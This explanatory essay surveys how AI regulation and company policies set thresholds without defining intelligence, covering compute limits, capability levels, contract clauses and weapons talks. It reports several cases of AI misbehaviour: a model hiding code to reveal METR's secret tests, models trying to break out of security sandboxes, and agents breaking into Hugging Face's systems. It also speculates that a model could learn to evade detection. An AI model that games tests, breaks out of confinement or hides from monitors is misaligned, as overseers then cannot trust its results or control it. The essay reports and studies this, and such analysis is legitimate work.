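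He called on Anthropic to publish its scores, and four days later it did. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shared the company's curve, on which the loss also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks a limit based on it would have drawbacks that a complete system of pacing would have to mitigate. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. He most wants to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, and he considers loss as one measure that might help.

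Both OpenAI essays propose using perplexity alongside other measures. Developers could agree to stop and demonstrate their safeguards when a model's loss fell below a certain value or the model passed a test of some dangerous skill, whichever came first. They would use the loss as a warning of abilities that nobody had thought to test, and the tests to detect abilities that came from later training. Neither part of this rule requires a definition of intelligence, though the developers would have to agree on the text used to measure loss, how to count tokens and which skills to test.

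Someone would still have to choose the lowest loss a model may reach in pretraining. Nobody has managed to predict which abilities appear at which loss, so people have experience only with the losses that models have already reached. Setting the first limit at the lowest of these would stop pretraining from advancing until monitoring had caught up. Any lower limit would let developers build models whose abilities nobody can yet describe.

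## Limits set by computing power and by named abilities

OpenAI proposes limits on perplexity because it regards perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's intelligence. Other rules don't use an approximation of intelligence. Some take effect when a developer trains a model with a certain amount of computing power, and others when a model can do a specific dangerous thing, such as break into well-defended computers.

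### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind that chatbots run on. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many other systems, according to the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. Significant generality is close to what many people mean by intelligence, but the definition includes no way to measure it. In practice, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10<sup>23</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) to train it, each a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

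Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's "high-impact capabilities". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition compares models only with each other, so it doesn't require an absolute scale of capability. However, a model could drop out of the category as other models improve, without becoming any less dangerous.

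Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP) in total. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Ten thousand of them running at half that speed would reach 10<sup>25</sup> in about 23 days.

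A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. It can dispute the presumption at the same time by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes that this argument has to rest on what the model can do. Reaching the computing threshold therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the outcome depends on the model's capabilities.

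The Commission can also add a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the models above it. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. According to the text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

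Developers of all general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, attack it themselves to find its weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer that passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP faces more duties and more oversight, but it can still train an even larger model.

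### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Under a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developers would have to stop. The draft shows how governments might carry out the ban on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people called for in 2025. Its limits are far lower than the EU's:

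| Training compute | EU AI Act | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No special rules | Developers need approval and monitoring |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | General-purpose rules apply | No further training of models that predate the treaty |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | General-purpose rules apply | No training at all |
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | No training at all |

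The prohibition would cover models no larger than some that people could already download in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous machine, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive performance is so far above the human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test a machine for this. Scher and colleagues avoid the need for such a test with a clause that requires everyone to assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A government caught with a secret training run could not defend itself by showing that the model was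 not very intelligent, whereas a developer could at least try that argument under the EU's rules.

Under this clause, inspectors need to count computing operations, which mostly means keeping track of chips. The treaty would prohibit anyone from keeping more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals would break the rule by accident. Even at full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup>. Governments would look for hidden chips through sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence services.

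The United States and China would run the treaty together, and each could veto the decisions of its technical body. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could start with diplomacy and sanctions and then use other means to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up some useful AI, that inspections could reveal secrets, and that a government might abuse its new surveillance powers.

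### Why computing power is a weak proxy

Computing power appeals to regulators because they can count it and developers know early how much they will use. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the AI Act's reasoning that companies have to set aside computing resources before they train a model, so they should know before the model is finished that they will pass the threshold.

The main weakness of a limit on computing power is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train today would take 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. Under the treaty, a developer could then, without asking anyone, train a model as capable as one that is now prohibited. If the trend continued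 for long enough, people could train such models on home computers.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for the same performance by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress at the average rate. After a discovery like this, a limit that had seemed cautious might suddenly be too high.

For these reasons Scher and colleagues would restrict research on better training methods as well as training itself. Above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. Governments would check on researchers by interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers, which is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a limit on computing power restrains ability only as long as nobody finds better training methods,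 and preventing that means supervising what scientists work on, which makes the treaty much more intrusive than a limit on chips.

The proxy can also fail for two models from the same company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that OpenAI used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, released earlier in 2025. GPT-5 was still more capable, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into the stages after pretraining. A rule that ranked the two by training compute would have treated GPT-4.5, the weaker model, as more dangerous.

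Training compute also does not measure what happens once a model is in use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks because of how many people they reach, how easily they scale, or their "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. One of the Act's recitals, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires thresholds to be "strong predictors of generality" and of a model's capabilities and risks. Training compute was a better predictor when companies improved their models mainly by making them bigger. The Commission must amend the threshold when algorithms or chips improve, and can add a dangerous model that falls below it in the meantime. Officials can therefore use computing power to decide which models to examine first, even if it is not a good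 measure of danger.

### OpenAI's Critical level, from test to consequence

AI companies have policies that name the dangerous ability itself. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High level and a Critical level for cybersecurity. Both concern exploits, which are ways of using a flaw in software to make a computer do something its owner would not allow. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

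According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model is at the High level if it can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems from a distance, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites. The Critical level, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets it out, has two alternative conditions:

- Without human help, the model can find flaws in many important systems that are hardened against attack, and write working zero-day exploits for them, from the mildest to the most severe.
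- Given only a general goal, the model can plan a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, and OpenAI began responding before it was sure the model had done so. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It then delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it worked on safeguards and ran more tests.

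Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model has to turn known flaws into exploits. Memorization may have contributed to the score, since the flaws were public and may have been covered in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two previously unreported flaws and used them in an exploit.

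Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found a way to take over a computer when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account complete control of the machine. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The designation meant that OpenAI needed safeguards against two dangers: that criminals would use Astra, and that Astra might attack something on its own initiative. To address the first, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping, it refused 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for the second, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks along with a tempting opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without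 its usual safeguards, tried to break in in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's reasoning and stop actions that appear unauthorised.

OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned its safeguards might mistakenly interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

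Nobody had to measure Astra's intelligence or compare it with a person's, but OpenAI did have to interpret its own definition. The first condition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert tests that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI decided that these tests, together with the other results, were enough. If it erred, it erred on the side of caution, but a company under commercial pressure could use the same freedom to decide that one browser and one operating system were not "many". OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the tests and judged the results, so outsiders have to trust it on all three.

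### Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic defines two levels of model ability related to chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. In its summary of the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

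In writing about an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes the first threshold. A conclusive test would involve watching novices make nerve gas. The company therefore treats its models as if they have the ability and deploys them with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and block them.

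Anthropic decided, however, that Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, the second level, because it could not replace scarce human experts. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce original ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on the abstracts of papers. It also made scientific errors that users unfamiliar with the field missed. Anthropic still gave it broader biology safeguards than CB-1 models such as Opus 5 have, so the company does not wait for proof that a model has reached CB-2 before adding restrictions beyond those CB-1 requires.

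This caution has drawbacks, because much of biology has both good and bad uses. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* gives the example of a live vaccine, which researchers cannot develop without growing the organism they want to stop. A classifier that blocks instructions for growing it will hinder vaccine research as well as terrorism.

An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urges Anthropic to strengthen its evidence by developing new CB-2 tests with other organisations, running more tests that involve people and commissioning independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had last introduced an automated CB-2 test in May 2026. An old test can make a threshold look further away than it is if newer models have abilities that the test does not measure.

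For AI research, another ability on its list, Anthropic's evidence includes a score on a test made from engineering problems that its own staff have solved. It thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score 85 per cent. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 per cent. A test score is easier to check than a judgement about new ideas, but the 85 per cent figure is Anthropic's estimate, since no model has yet replaced its researchers.

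### Abilities that nobody put on the list

The most serious objection to such lists is that they include only the dangers somebody has thought of. OpenAI expects its next models to have new abilities but does not know which. One of those models could turn out to be extraordinarily good at working out which employee would give it a password, and how to ask. It might still be rated safe on every test of hacking and weapons design, and its developer would then have no reason to add safeguards.

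A list of abilities can also be incomplete because testers usually examine one model at a time. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that millions of models and agents working together already have abilities that no single model has, and calls this a distributed superintelligence. Bostrom probably would not call it that, since he excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition. Whichever definition regulators use, they may need to test groups of agents separately.

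The usual reply is that people can revise a list. The European Commission explains that it can change the training threshold, and the AI Act also lets it update the criteria for designating models. OpenAI and Anthropic can add an ability to their policies at any time. Revision works if the new ability first appears in a test or does limited damage when it first appears in the world, but not if the first sign of it is a catastrophe.

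Legislators have had a similar problem with drugs. When a government bans a drug by name, chemists can sell a slightly different one until the government bans that too, and some of their customers die in the meantime. In 2016 the United Kingdom banned the supply of any substance that affects the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol and caffeine, so officials no longer had to predict what the chemists would invent.

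The list of approved techniques in the draft treaty works the same way. Scher and colleagues do not have to foresee which abilities a new training method would produce, because developers could not use the method until somebody had approved it. However, this would prohibit many harmless methods along with the dangerous ones. A company can adopt a list of dangerous abilities on its own, but few companies would voluntarily restrict themselves to permitted methods while their competitors did not have to. A list of permitted methods therefore probably needs a treaty.

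Agreeing on a definition of intelligence would not fill the gaps in a list of dangers. Researchers could all accept Legg and Hutter's formula and still not know what the next model will be able to do.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even when everyone agrees which ability matters, a test's result can depend heavily on how the testers score it. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks. Its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length defined as the time the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

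Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
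|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The way testers count cheating can change whether a task falls within a model's horizon. Suppose a model attempts a twelve-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and the task is beyond its horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the task is comfortably within the horizon. If the testers discard the four attempts in which it cheated, it has succeeded in three out of six, or 50 per cent, and the task is exactly at the horizon.

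Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. That helps explain why the upper end of the middle estimate is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded instead from other OpenAI test results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

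If a law required safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method and covered under the other two. Lawmakers could choose a method in advance, but the best choice depends on what they want to know. The usual method counts cheating as failure, which suits an employer who wants to know how much useful work a model can do. It suits an overseer less well, because it lowers a model's score for the behaviour an overseer has most reason to fear. A model that can find a hole in a test may also be able to find one in the software that confines it.

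In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI responded with better isolation, monitoring and training. A definition of intelligence would probably not have helped, since none of these measures depends on one.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that hardly misbehaved, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that nobody can rule this out by testing a model just before release, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. For this evaluation, OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the arrangement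 as formal oversight.

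## Contracts, accords and weapons talks that turn on a disputed word

OpenAI and Anthropic can each decide what their own thresholds mean. Settling a word's meaning is harder for two parties who sign the same document, because one may gain by interpreting it differently. On the agreement reading, such differences either prevent a common rule or mean the parties later discover that they agreed to different things. Companies and governments have tested this with "AGI", "autonomous weapon" and "superintelligence".

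### The AGI clause

For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*) traces the wording from July 2019, when OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

The only public definition at that time was in OpenAI's charter, which depends on outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". This is hard to use in a contract because "most" can be measured in different ways. A system might do nearly all office work better than people but be unable to lay bricks or bathe a patient. Whether it met the definition would depend on whether one counted jobs, hours or wages, and on whether physical work counted at all. OpenAI would have gained from a generous count and Microsoft from a strict one. In 2023 the columnist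 Matt Levine joked that OpenAI might one day build a superintelligence, hand its investors a cheque for their capped return and say "bye".

The 2023 agreement reportedly used the $100 billion profit test instead. According to press reports that Willison quotes, that was roughly the maximum total profit OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The figure therefore protected the investors and had little to do with what the machine could do. A price war between AI companies could have delayed "AGI" by years without making any model less capable. The test was also open to dispute, because the systems only had to be capable of generating the profits, which somebody would have had to forecast.

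In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that this power had previously belonged to OpenAI's board alone. OpenAI's announcement gives no criteria for the panel to apply. Courts do similar work when they decide whether a driver took "reasonable care", but they can compare thousands of earlier cases, and the panel would have had none.

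A great deal of money depended on the panel. Its verdict would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless 2030 came first. In February 2026 the companies stated jointly that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced terms under which neither mattered:

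| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | To 2032, exclusive until AGI | To 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell access to its models | Mostly on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any company's cloud |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | To 2030, up to a total cap |

The payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

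The two companies worked together for almost seven years. During that time, the test changed from one based on work to one based on profit, and a panel replaced a board as the judge of whether it had been met. The companies did not need a settled definition to sign a contract, but the disputed word made the contract unstable, and they eventually removed the word.

Replacing a definition with a date works well for royalties, because each side mainly wants to know how much it will receive and for how long. It would not work for a safety rule, because a date has no connection with what machines can do. A law that required safeguards from 2032 could come years too late or burden harmless machines. The original clause, though poorly drafted, was tied to capability and would have kept OpenAI's most powerful technology out of Microsoft's commercial licence. The terms Microsoft announced in April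 2026 would stay the same even if OpenAI built a machine that outperformed everybody at everything.

### Autonomous weapons and the search for a definition

Governments have argued for even longer about autonomous weapons. Talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the treaty's members set up a group of governmental experts in 2016, and the group has met every year since.

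Some early definitions of autonomous weapons covered only very intelligent ones. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent. China's 2018 list of their characteristics included being impossible to switch off and learning in ways that exceed human expectations. No army had an obvious use for a weapon it could not switch off, so a country could have supported a ban on weapons defined this way without giving anything up.

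States also disagreed about whether a definition was necessary. Russia wanted a working definition that would satisfy engineers, soldiers and lawyers and cover both existing and future weapons. The United States thought a shared understanding of the weapons' general characteristics was enough, and opposed drafting a definition with a ban in mind. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that governments simply start negotiating a treaty to keep meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapons.

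The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase moves attention from the machine to the person in charge of it, so nobody has to decide how intelligent a weapon must be to count as autonomous. But "meaningful" is vague too. One operator may approve every strike after looking at a screen for two seconds. Another may spend a day studying an empty stretch of sea, then allow a weapon to attack any warship that enters it during the next hour. The second operator does not approve each target but may understand far better than the first what is going to happen.

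American policy uses a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". By September 2025 the experts were working with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which seems to borrow from both. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that delegates were still debating what this meant and how to characterise the weapons. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, writes that the chair rewrote the text characterising the weapons during the week, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then suggested its own wording for their critical functions.

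### The formula the experts found

By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on wording. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in carrying out those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person set the parameters of its targets. A drone told to attack any tank in a certain valley is therefore autonomous if it finds and strikes the tanks without further human help.

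The definition of an autonomous weapon does not refer to intelligence. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons do not use AI at all, while some military drones are not autonomous because a person makes all the decisions about force. A machine's intelligence therefore does not determine whether it meets the definition. This fits the ICRC's concern that whoever launches such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where.

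The definition still leaves difficult cases. Anews describes the weapons as selecting and engaging targets, without the word "identify". A sea mine triggered by a ship's magnetic field arguably selects and engages the ship, but it is less clear that the mine identifies it. A government that wanted to keep such mines would have reason to insist on including "identify". The experts could settle such cases one at a time, as lawyers do with most definitions, without a theory of machine minds.

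Support for moving to negotiations grew as the text improved. In January, Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, found cautious optimism about the text but some remaining concerns. By August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of it, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The group working on the text adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair later told a United Nations (2026) preparatory meeting. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries took part in the consensus.

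### The November 2026 conference

If the lack of a definition had been holding governments back, they should now have been able to start negotiating a treaty. In November the convention's members met for a week to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted by the end of the year.

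Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the talks failed just before five in the morning on 21 November, after an all-night session could not overcome Russian objections. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. The conference asked the experts to work on an instrument for two more years. They will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

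Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty was still possible. But Tegmark, who had proposed requiring proofs from AI systems, told the Los Angeles Times that states had agreed it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (*Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

The outcome suggests that national interests, more than the dispute over a definition, prevented a treaty. Russia had asked for a definition and the United States had thought it unnecessary, yet both resisted binding rules once the experts had agreed on a text. Both are developing such weapons, and the Los Angeles Times reports that both want fewer restrictions on doing so. The convention also works by consensus, so a single member can block an agreement. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly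 committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

The same convention has failed with weapons that are much easier to define. In 2008, about a hundred countries agreed outside the convention to ban cluster bombs, which scatter smaller bombs. The convention's talks on them collapsed in 2011. Everyone knew what the weapons were, but the members could not agree on how many to prohibit.

A reasonable objection to this reading is that the experts agreed on their text "without prejudging its nature", so nobody had yet decided whether it would be binding. Governments can be relaxed about a definition that doesn't bind them. If the formula were part of a binding treaty, the argument about sea mines might start again, this time with the navies taking part. The long dispute over the definition may therefore have been partly about which weapons each country could keep. If so, a better definition would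 not have ended it, because the countries that disliked the formula would have been objecting to what it covered.

Some of the remaining disagreements are plainly about which weapons to restrict, since a government can understand a proposal perfectly and still reject it. For example, in a paper for the experts' final session, ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a bridge that an army happens to be using.

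The states that want a treaty could avoid the veto by negotiating one elsewhere, as they did for cluster bombs, but it would probably not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons. The problem would be worse for a treaty on superintelligence, because a ban that left out the United States or China would leave out most of the companies able to break it.

### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

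In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

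The two conditions for lifting the prohibition concern control and consent. Scientists would have to agree that the machine was controllable. They might do so without agreeing on what intelligence is, but they would still need to know which machines the prohibition covered. The draft treaty with caps on computing power defines superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity, while the statement uses performance on cognitive tasks. A machine that could design and release a series of plagues but could not follow the plot of a novel would meet the treaty's definition but probably not the statement's. People who favor either definition can sign the same petition because it is not binding.

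Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill counts an AI as superintelligent if it outdoes people at mental work in most fields, or if it could act in ways that would destroy humanity or strip it of power. The House version also sets a compute threshold. It would pause work on any system trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations until a new federal department has staff and safety rules, and the department's head would adjust that threshold every year.

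People who recklessly break some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, so its definition matters far more than the petition's. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, and a defendant could fairly ask which fields count and how anyone compared the machine with people in each. Prosecutors would find it much easier to prove how much computing power the defendant used. The bill has not become law, and although the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, it is still unclear what the new majority will do about AI, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

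### The exchange in Persuasion

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, published "We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence" in the online magazine Persuasion. A critic replied there that the argument rests on three mistaken assumptions: that people can measure intelligence objectively and compare machines with humans, that machines will improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop goals of their own.

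On the first point, the critic holds that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty or virtue than a quantity. He cites the psychologist Howard Gardner, who proposed in 1983 that there are several kinds of intelligence, including musical and interpersonal ones. He adds that a machine can pass the bar exam, which is largely a test of memory, without being fit to practise law.

The point about the bar exam is good and applies to any threshold based on exam scores. Gardner's theory gives the critic less support than he suggests, because Spearman found that scores on different mental tests tend to rise together. Even if the critic is right that intelligence resembles beauty, legislators can write a precise rule about something subjective by choosing a boundary that everyone can check, though they may put it in the wrong place. Since 1949 British law has allowed officials to protect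 areas of outstanding natural beauty, which they did by drawing boundaries on maps. A farmer who wants to build a barn can look up whether his field is inside one.

The critic also needs a boundary, because he wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve "at least the more powerful of these emerging systems", and somebody would have to decide which systems those are. He would also welcome an international statement that using AI to design deadly viruses is unacceptable. His difference with Miotti is therefore mostly about how likely a catastrophe is and what would be lost under a ban, and they could still disagree about this even if they agreed on a definition of superintelligence. He points out that the AI that could design a virus might also help to develop a vaccine, and that a ban could prevent both.

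### The White House Accord and the renaming of AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories committed themselves to four layers of oversight, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use;
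- an internal team that checks these controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The detailed accounts of the accord mention no definition of "super intelligence", and none of the four commitments needs one. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the people behind the accord want these measures at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". In practice, the important word is "frontier", which usually means the most advanced models of the day.

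Six rival companies and a government adopted a common text without settling what its title means, partly because the text required little of them. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it creates no legal duties and sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides for no common auditor or single method of testing. The companies plan to meet regularly to develop standards.

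The companies that signed may find that they agreed to different things. Their auditors will check whether the controls operate "as intended", and each company decides what it intends. One might design its controls to stop a model whenever it tries to enter another organisation's computers. Another might only record the attempt and review it the next morning. Both could pass their audits. A definition of superintelligence would not help, because the companies need to agree on what the controls must do.

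On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For now, the new term covers exactly what the law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the legal definition. It covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that people set, so it includes a program that suggests films.

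Within a single week, American politicians used the same word for machines that could destroy humanity and for software that recommends comedies. Courts are unlikely to confuse the two meanings and read Sanders's bill as a ban on spam filters, because the bill has its own definition and the order cannot change a statute. But the confusion could grow, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition to the president. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not require anyone to publish the proposal. If Congress adopted a broader or narrower definition, existing laws that refer to artificial intelligence could begin to cover different products.

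Business Today contrasts the order with Bostrom's definition, under which superintelligence is still hypothetical. Trump said the new name better reflected what the technology can do, and called "super" "the best word of all" and the simplest.

### Two names for one dialogue

The United States and China have also begun talks on AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two names mean the same thing under an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September.

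The two governments agreed to meet despite the difference in names. A common rule faces more serious obstacles. Two days before the announcement, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued at the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, Mondaq reports. A government that takes this view would object to a treaty on superintelligence however well the treaty defined the word.

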